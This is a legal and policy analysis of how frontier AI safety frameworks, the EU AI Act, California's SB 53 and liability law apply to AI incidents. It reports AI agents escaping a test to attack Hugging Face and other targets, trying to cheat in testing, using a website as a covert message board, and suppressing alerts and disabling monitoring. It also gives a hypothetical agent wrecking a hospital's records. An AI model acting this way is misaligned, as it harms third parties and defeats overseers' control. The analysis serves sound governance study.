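Frontier developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, but their frameworks differ on what happens if the safeguards are not ready.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally included the strongest promise, which was to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's safety measures. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause would not help if less careful competitors carried on. That argument is reasonable, but it also applied when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

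OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capability, and also during development for models that reach "critical" capability. An April 2025 revision allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Google also warns that its precautions are less valuable if other companies do not adopt them.

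All three companies have made some of their caution depend on what competitors do. This can be sensible for a single company, but if each waits for the others, none of them slows down. A law that bound all of them would remove that excuse for waiting, which may be the best argument for such a law.

The companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report several weeks later, although it had promised at an international summit to be open about its testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a model, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

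Independent assessments have been fairly critical. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants stricter rules, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The institute has strong views about how dangerous AI is, so another grader might have given higher grades. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is more informative because they examined OpenAI's own records. Neither group had a legal right to that access, so OpenAI could have refused it.

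### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of disclosure can make a good case. Nobody yet knows which safety tests work best, so a law that prescribed one could force companies to keep using it after it had become useless. Companies can change a framework as soon as researchers learn something new. Disclosure also adds little work, because large developers already write most of these documents, and SB 53 accepts an ordinary model report if it contains the required information.

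The events of July and August are evidence that developers benefit from learning about each other's incidents. Anthropic found its own three intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and no regulator ordered the search. If every developer had to disclose such cases, others might find problems they currently miss.

Disclosure works only if someone acts on the information. Californians can learn from a transparency report that a model is dangerous, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to delay its release. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the report is false or missing, or if the company broke its own framework. A company can therefore release a model that poses a serious risk and still comply, provided it describes the risk truthfully and follows its framework, even a weak one. A court might still intervene under an older law. California is asking one to do so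 with OpenAI, but that lawsuit came four months after the attack.

Five of the legislators who sponsored the state laws seem to share this worry. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026), they urged developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing frontier development that outsiders could verify. They said that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe, and that technical progress was likely to outrun government. They did not mean pacing to replace laws, but their doubt that government can keep up is striking because they sponsored three new ones. Their proposal would also require companies to rely on one another's restraint, which the companies' own frameworks show they are reluctant to do.

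A power to stop releases also has risks. Officials could block a useful model because they misunderstood a test or because its developer had annoyed the government. Large companies could cope with a slow approval process more easily than small ones. Delaying a release also would not have prevented July's accident, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

These are reasons to limit the power rather than do without it. The law could let a regulator suspend a release or a test for a few weeks when a developer's own evidence shows a serious danger, with a quick appeal to a court. Aviation authorities ground planes on a similar basis. The Commission already has most of this power for models on the European market, so the states would not have to invent it. For a test, however, someone would first have to tell the regulator about the warning signs, so the power would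 not have helped on 27 June without a duty to report near misses.

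## Whether the rules reach foreign, internal and open-weight systems

A regulator with the power to suspend a dangerous model can use it only if the law covers that model. Reach depends on four boundaries:

- Territory: where the developer, the users and the people harmed are.
- Stage of development: whether the developer is still training or testing the model, uses it internally or has put it on the market.
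- Form of release: whether the developer runs the model on its own servers or publishes the weights.
- Type of user: whether the system serves civilians or a military or intelligence service.

Falling outside any one of these can be enough to exempt a model from the law. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which sells in Europe, and it had no military purpose. But OpenAI had never put the model on the market, and lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applied.

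### Foreign developers

Article 2 of the AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they place AI on the EU market or if people in the EU use their systems' output. The Act therefore applies to a Swiss firm that ranks job applicants for an employer in Madrid, even if its software runs in Zurich. Most foreign developers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact.

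EU rules can also affect people outside Europe. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and other governments may copy the rule.

How far companies apply the EU AI Act's rules outside Europe depends on whether they can offer a different version in Europe. Training and testing a frontier model costs so much that nobody is likely to do it separately for Europe, so a test that a developer runs to satisfy the EU's AI Office also protects people in Kenya. Filters are easier to vary by country. xAI, for example, blocked Grok's sexual deepfakes only where they were illegal. Governments have been slow to copy the Act. South Korea's duties for powerful models resemble Europe's, but New York and Illinois took their wording from California.

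A developer could also avoid the AI Act by staying out of the European market. In 2024, Meta used a licence clause to withhold the image-reading versions of its Llama models from companies and individuals in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, mainly privacy law. Europeans would lose access to a product withheld this way, but AI agents running on it could still harm them.

Fines are hard to collect from a company with no assets in the EU. The American company Clearview AI built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, and French, Italian, Greek and Dutch regulators have fined it more than €90 million in total under privacy law. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed because both have offices in Dublin and many paying customers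 in Europe, while a Chinese developer that only publishes weights may have neither.

### The exemption for research and testing

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model or system before it goes on the market or into service. Both spare laboratories from applying product rules to models and systems that may never become products. But frontier developers often run their most dangerous tests before release.

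Küsters's commentary for the German think tank CEP, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the July attack probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. The main model was unreleased and the test was internal, so Article 2(8) applies. The duty to report serious incidents in Article 55(1)(c) binds only providers of models already on the market. The Act's definitions support this reading. Article 2(1)(a) covers AI systems once a company puts them "into service", but general-purpose models only once it places them on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models that developers use for research before release from the definition of a general-purpose model.

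The argument that the EU AI Act covers unreleased models rests on how companies use them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that under Article 3(11) a company can put a system into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Adding the tools, software and permissions a model needs to act as an agent turns it into a system. A developer that gives its European staff an unreleased coding agent would therefore bring the underlying model under the Act. The Commission's guidelines support this argument by listing use for "internal processes" as one way of placing a model on the market.

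Pistillo also reads the research exemption narrowly. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither. He borrows the distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption might cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but it would not cover a model that helps to build the next commercial one. A court might instead follow EU data-protection law, which defines scientific research broadly and counts privately funded work.

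These arguments are stronger for an agent that staff already use than for one under test. Even Pistillo places testing before internal deployment outside the Act. The last sentence of Article 2(8) denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, but it may not cover this case, even though the agents attacked a real company. The Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside one.

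A simpler argument for covering the July attack is that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. A model on the EU market remains subject to Article 55 while its developer tests it, so coverage may depend on the exact dates of the release and the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the attack but that future incidents may not have to be reported. If every agent in the next attack runs on an unreleased model that staff don't yet use, Küsters's reading will be hard to rebut.

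### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

When the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, the unit that uses them had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

Reports differ on when the Commission first used these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests for information to October. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the first requests in an interview on 26 August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had sent them that week to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name the developers. It asked how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside testers and how they monitored use after release. It also questioned more than 30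 companies about copyright.

On 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) publicly identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. In a speech in Dublin, also on 14 October, Virkkunen listed much the same subjects as in August. The first requests therefore date from late August. The two companies may have received theirs in October, or the public may only have learned of them then.

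A request for information is not a formal proceeding. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises a separate regulation, in force since 10 August, on how the Commission opens cases that may end in a fine. Once a case is open, the company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings. In early December the Commission had not opened a case against either company. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it might do so that month or in January, but a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc reports. Headlines in October saying that the EU was investigating the two companies were therefore only loosely accurate.

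The requests still have some force, because a company that ignores a first one can receive a second and then a fine for not answering. If formal cases follow, they may concern risk assessment more than reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The research exemption and timing would still be obstacles, because the exemption could apply and the attack happened about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission would have a stronger case over failings that continued after 2 August.

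OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, though that doesn't prove it was required to. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no report on a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers revealed that incident in September. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. It also didn't report a case in which agents used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act's vague wording makes easy.

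On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss of control. The same day, Virkkunen said existing rules were perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her claim was premature because nobody had yet tested in court whether the rules apply before release.

### Models that stay inside the company

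Many legal duties begin when a company releases a model, so they never apply to a model it keeps internal. Some delay before release is normal, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. But in November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both held models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

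The table compares the duties at each stage for a model above both laws' computation thresholds.

| What a large developer is doing | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10²⁵ operations, at least if it plans to sell the model in the EU | Must have a published safety framework that covers internal use |
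| Testing it before staff use it | Probably exempt if the model is not on the market | Must report critical incidents, most of which require an injury |
| Letting staff use it | Arguably covered if they use it or its output in the EU | Must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| Releasing it | All duties apply | Must publish a report on the model and its risks |

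California's SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the EU's law because it mentions such use explicitly. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the assessments that companies must summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a duty to summarise assessments without such a standard can give companies an incentive to assess their models less often or less carefully. They prefer regular reports on unreleased models, regardless of what the company chooses to assess. They also criticise limits in some state laws on sharing what officials learn about internal use, since a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to act on a warning about a dangerous model.

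In Europe, whether the rules cover internal models depends largely on another part of Recital 97, which exempts a developer's own model if the company uses it only for "purely internal processes" that it does not need in order to offer others a product or service, as long as people's rights are unaffected. The exemption would cover a model that sorts office mail, but probably not one that writes most of the code for the developer's next commercial model. Frontier developers are likely to use their best models for that kind of coding.

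Geography may be a bigger obstacle. Under Pistillo's readings, the AI Act applies only if someone uses the agent, or its output, in the EU. If a company reserved its best model for engineers in San Francisco and kept the results there, the Act would probably not apply, even though the risk to European computers would be the same.

### Open weights

Open-weight models are not exempt from the EU AI Act, because publishing a model's weights in the EU normally counts as placing it on the market. A model that can generate text and took at least 10²³ operations to train will probably count as general-purpose, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. If the licence is free and open, the developer can skip most of the technical documentation but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. This exemption does not apply to models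 with systemic risk. According to Wilson Sonsini, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The rules work less well once someone other than the developer has modified the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that person becomes the model's provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and even then their obligations cover only the modification. For a model trained with 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to take more than 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is over twice the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Removing safeguards costs far less than that much computation. In 2023, researchers removed them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

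A person who does this will therefore almost never take on a model provider's duties. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it published, and should have considered before release how easily people could remove the safeguards.

Anyone who turns the altered model into a product and offers it under their own name becomes the provider of an AI system. They must obey the bans on harmful manipulation and non-consensual sexual images and, if they sell it for use in hiring, the duties for high-risk systems once those take effect. National regulators would usually supervise the product, because the AI Office supervises systems mainly when the same company provides both the model and the system, as the European Commission explains. Neither they nor the AI Office can do much about someone who posts altered weights anonymously from outside the EU.

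The AI Act may burden some people who pose little danger. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models or code alongside their papers can fall under the Act despite its research exemption. A university group that shares a modest model could therefore have more legal duties than a company that keeps a much stronger one internal. The duties for ordinary open models are light, so this problem is smaller than the gap for internal models, but it still gives developers a reason not to share their work.

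### Military and intelligence users

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it applies to private contractors as well as armies, but the Act still covers ordinary police work. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Council of Europe's convention also excludes national defence and lets its members exempt national security activities. In California, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

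The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as an agent that an army trains to break into enemy networks. The word "exclusively" narrows this gap, because if an intelligence service uses the same commercial model as everyone else, the developer probably still has its usual duties for that model.

That omission is worrying because such an agent would deliberately do what OpenAI's agents did by accident, and it could also spread further than intended. In 2017, the destructive program NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but they need not publish the result, and the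 United States has never ratified it. Neither rule requires an army to tell another country that it has lost control of an agent.

### An agent in California and a hospital in Antwerp

Suppose that in December 2026 a large Californian developer tests an agent's hacking skills. The agent runs on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the company has not released the model or let staff use it for other work.

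A company covered by California's SB 53 must follow its own safety framework when it tests a model internally, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to start the test. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act probably exempts such a test.

When a company discovers that its AI agent has gotten onto the internet but nobody has been hurt, California requires a report only if the agent deceived the company in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. EU law doesn't clearly require companies to report such near misses either.

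On Wednesday the agent breaks into a hospital in Antwerp and deletes its laboratory records while looking for somewhere to store files. Surgeons cancel operations, and ambulances go to other hospitals. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires a large hospital to send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Privacy law also gives it 72 hours to report a breach of patients' data. These rules apply whatever caused the failure, but the hospital can't report who attacked it if it doesn't know.

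On Thursday a patient dies after a longer ambulance journey. California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident to include a loss of control that causes death, in California or elsewhere. The company might dispute that its agent caused this death. If the law applies, the company must tell California within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are still in imminent danger. The law does not clearly require it to tell the hospital or the Belgian government.

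The EU's definition fits the death more easily because it covers a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). But the duty to report applies to providers of models on the market. If the agent had run on a model the company already sold in Europe, the company would have had to inform the AI Office without undue delay. Because the model was unreleased, the company can argue that it doesn't have to report to the EU at all.

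A lawyer for the hospital might reply that the agent's commands were output "used in the Union", which would bring the system under Article 2(1)(c). That argument is probably weak, since nobody in Belgium used the commands and the company never intended them to go there. The Commission's power to take a model off the market would not help, because this model was never on the market. Belgian prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone intended the break-in, which leaves the hospital and the patient's family to sue for damages.

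If the hospital were in Nairobi, the company would have the same duties in California, but the EU's cybersecurity and privacy rules would not apply to the hospital. If the developer were Chinese and did no business in California or Europe, SB 53 and the AI Act would probably not lead to a report. In the original case, a duty to report Tuesday's escape within hours could have given Antwerp some warning if officials in California knew whom to contact in Belgium.

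## Liability and compensation for harm across borders

The family of the patient who died in Antwerp could sue the Californian developer. Even if they won, they could collect only what the company's money and insurance would cover. The United States might also owe Belgium compensation for failing to supervise the company, but that would be a question of international law, separate from the family's lawsuit. A country can have good rules for deciding fault but almost none to ensure payment or to settle what states owe each other.

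### Proving fault

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable damage. A product liability case requires proof of a defect rather than carelessness, meaning the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Tran argues that AI makes both carelessness and defects hard to prove, because nobody can fully explain a model's behaviour, the system may change after release, several companies may have contributed to it, and the victim has little of the evidence.

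Suppose a Peruvian exporter uses an AI agent to book freight, and the agent sends forty containers of grapes to the wrong port, where they rot. An American company trained the model, an Indian firm built the agent, and the exporter's own clerk typed a vague instruction. Each can plausibly blame the other two. There may be no single faulty part to show a court, as there can be in an aircraft case, and the agent may book the freight correctly when an expert repeats the instruction.

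An AI system's opacity matters less when people made the mistake. A court could decide whether OpenAI was careless in July by asking whether staff should have stopped the test after the alert on 27 June, without needing to know why the agents tried to cheat. Accidents during testing may therefore be among the easier cases to prove, provided the victim can find out whose agent it was.

Foreseeability has also become easier to prove. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, written for the insurance industry, Douglas names foreseeability and causation as the two main problems AI creates for tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Since July, no developer can plausibly argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

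Courts can deny compensation for purely financial losses even when the carelessness is obvious. In 2019, California's highest court ruled that businesses near a huge natural gas leak could not sue for negligence over lost income, because the gas had not injured them or damaged their property. A shop that closes for a week because an AI agent has disabled a payment network would face the same objection.

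Contracts may not help customers, since technology agreements usually put the risk on them rather than on the supplier, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all of that risk. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for the companies that develop the models.

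### Which court, and whose law

The Antwerp family would probably prefer to sue at home. EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so a Belgian court would judge the developer by Belgian law. But if the developer had no assets in Europe, the family would need an American court to enforce the judgment. Californian courts generally enforce foreign awards of compensation, but not foreign fines. The developer could still argue that Belgium had no authority over a company that never meant to send anything there.

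Suing in California would avoid that argument, although American judges can dismiss a case if another country's courts are better placed to hear it. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of an American company, Union Carbide, and the Indian government sued the parent company in New York. In 1986 the judge dismissed the case so that it could be heard in India. Union Carbide settled three years later for $470 million, about a seventh of what the government had sought.

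*Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that the company could have prevented a school shooting by warning police about the killer's use of ChatGPT. The case concerns misuse, but it may show how American judges treat foreign claimants. A judge would have less reason to send the Antwerp case abroad than the Bhopal case, because the test, the staff and the logs would all be in California.

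### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU has dealt with part of the problem of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product.

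A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. These changes would help a patient injured by a medical chatbot, and Brian Hood's difficulty in finding someone to write to would matter less.

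The directive is much less useful for the dangers in premises 2 and 3. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property and data. The family in Antwerp could use it, but the hospital could not recover the cost of its deleted records. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, as the developer of an unreleased model would argue.

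A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims against companies that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about a high-risk system and presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who cannot use the product rules therefore depend on the ordinary negligence law of 27 countries, with no special help in obtaining a developer's records.

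### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a river.

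The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's own publications support this argument, since the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state also accuses the company of misleading the public about how carefully it ran such tests.

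According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. This detail may prove wrong, because OpenAI's published account is the reverse.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). Xinhua puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state also wants restitution and the surrender of any profits from the practices.

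The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. It would come to about $400,000 if the court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control once, but could be far larger if it counted misleading statements to customers. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one on advertising, for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

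OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's three intrusions support his claim that other laboratories face the same challenge, but the claim is weaker as a legal defence because American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried them.

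The nuisance claim is harder to predict. Nuisance law suits a continuing danger better than a finished accident, and Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's more recent disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But courts have been inconsistent about extending nuisance law to products. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California case over lead paint in old houses, while two years later Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance award against an opioid manufacturer.

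The complaint does not name SB 53, California's new law on frontier AI, among the laws listed at its head. The most likely reason is that the attack probably fell outside the law's reporting duty. SB 53 also mainly lets the state seek fines, while Bonta wants a court to change how the company tests. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to what the state alleges, but it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a claimant rely on breaches of other laws.

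California sued under its own laws, but an order to test agents safely would protect people elsewhere. The complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. Unlike damages, such an order would not compensate foreign victims.

### The company that has not sued

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not sued OpenAI by the end of September. A legal charity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued on 29 September. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to a computer or causes someone else to. It seeks legal costs and an order against further intrusions, but no damages.

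The word "knowingly" makes the case difficult, since nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST claims that the company knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The charity also relies on a Californian law, in force since January, that stops a developer or user of AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Even without that defence available to OpenAI, LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. OpenAI told WIRED that the suit was completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny.

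LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury. It says its staff lost dozens of hours briefing officials and others about the attack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim could succeed, but a charity suing over its own staff time is an unreliable way to enforce the law. If the victim of an accident has commercial reasons to keep quiet, liability may do little to deter future accidents.

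Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the attack, and in September asked for an injunction to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Fifteen states have demanded answers about the incident, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

### Paying without proof of fault

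Tran looks for alternatives in fields where lawsuits were unlikely to compensate victims. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies including the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up no-fault schemes for people in poorer countries whom a vaccine had seriously injured. Claimants had to link the injury to the vaccine but did not have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. The schemes also covered war zones and countries with weak courts. A similar fund for AI could help a patient in Nairobi who is harmed by an AI system and has no realistic chance of suing in San Francisco.

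Nuclear liability law is one model for handling bigger accidents. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to protect both the companies and the public. The Act required each operator to buy private insurance ($50–65 million, according to Tran) and added a government guarantee. Tran calls the government a guarantor of last resort, but its guarantee was limited to $500 million, and the Act capped the industry's liability at the sum of the insurance and the guarantee.

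The United States later replaced most of the government's share of nuclear accident compensation with a pool that plant operators fund themselves. After a serious accident at any American plant, every operator may have to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants. Frontier AI developers could set up a similar pool, but there are far fewer developers than reactors, so each would have to cover a much larger share.

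In Europe, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Brussels Convention that supplements it divide the cost of a nuclear accident into three layers. The table shows how these would apply to an accident that did €2 billion of damage, using the minimum amounts that Tran gives.

| Who pays | Amount | Damage still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, through private insurance | €700 million | €1,300 million |
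| The country where the reactor stands | €500 million | €800 million |
| All the member countries together | €300 million | €500 million |

The layers cover €1.5 billion of the €2 billion in losses, leaving €500 million unpaid. If victims shared the shortfall in proportion to their losses, each would receive 75% of what they lost, so a hospital that lost €4 million would receive €3 million. Some countries require more from their operators than the minimum, and Germany sets no upper limit on liability, so victims there might recover the rest.

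If the same €1.5 billion were available for harm from AI, it would be generous for an accident like the one in Antwerp. It would have covered less than a third of the $5.4 billion that CrowdStrike's faulty update reportedly cost the largest American companies, and it would cover under 2% of the $100 billion loss that experts in the MIT-led survey were given as an example of catastrophe.

### Making one company responsible

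The nuclear conventions also channel liability, making the operator alone responsible even if a supplier's faulty part or a terrorist attack caused the accident. Victims know whom to claim from and which country's courts to use, and suppliers do not each have to insure against the same disaster. Germany and Austria objected during the drafting that a careless supplier could escape responsibility altogether. The conventions allow this unfairness so that victims are paid faster.

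Tran doubts that channelling would suit AI, because the company closest to the victim may be a start-up with no money. If all liability for AskCPG's answers fell on Qmed, one serious error might bankrupt it, while Google and OpenAI paid nothing. Channelling all liability to the model's developer would also be a problem, because Moonshot would be liable for every product that anyone built on its published weights, even if they had deliberately removed its safeguards.

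Deciding who is liable is much easier when an AI agent escapes from a test, because the developer is also the operator and no customer is involved. A treaty could start with these accidents and leave chatbots and hiring tools to ordinary law.

A cross-border liability scheme for AI would still need a definition of an AI incident. Radiation is measurable, so people can usually agree on whether a nuclear accident has happened. But if an AI agent writes a faulty software update, an engineer approves it and a million computers crash, the cause might be AI or poor management, and an insurer and a victim would have strong reasons to disagree about which.

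The use of public money is the most contentious part. Vaccines protect even people who never take them, which helps to justify a public fund. Frontier developers work largely for profit, so if taxpayers covered the worst losses, companies would keep the gains from taking risks and pass on some of the cost. Tran reports that few scholars want the state to underwrite AI fully, except where governments themselves take part in the risky activity. A charge on developers would avoid most of this objection. A 1% charge on five companies with $20 billion each in annual revenue would raise $1 billion a year.

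Private insurers may not be willing to offer cover on terms that help victims. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London have begun to sell cover for AI errors, but in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Tran also cites Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety reports and called that year for AI companies to be forced to buy nuclear-style insurance.

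A treaty binds only the countries that join it. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the main nuclear liability conventions in 1986, and it paid nothing to foreign farmers whose crops Chernobyl fallout had contaminated. China has still not joined either convention. A compensation treaty for AI without the United States or China would leave out most frontier developers, so its members would mostly be insuring themselves against harm caused by companies in countries outside the treaty.

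### When one state must answer to another

A state is not normally responsible for what private companies do, but it can be responsible for failing to control them. Under the no-harm rule, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously damage other states. This standard, called due diligence, requires effort rather than success, so a state that regulated carefully would owe nothing for an accident it could not have prevented.

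The classic case of cross-border harm involved a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration. Canada paid $350,000 under that agreement and another $78,000 after the tribunal's first award in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal declared that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. It also ordered controls on the smelter's emissions.

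In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned the rule into a set of draft articles. Under these articles, states should require permission for hazardous activities, assess the risks to their neighbours beforehand and warn them promptly of an emergency. The articles cover unlikely disasters as well as likely but lesser harms, which fits frontier AI well. They have never become a treaty, but lawyers treat parts of them as evidence of existing international law.

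The International Court of Justice applied the rule to climate change in an advisory opinion of July 2025. It found that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. It also found that a state can be responsible even when many others contributed to the damage. That answers one objection to applying the rule to AI, which is that several countries may have hosted the developer, the servers and the firm that adapted the model. The opinion is not binding, though, and it concerns the environment.

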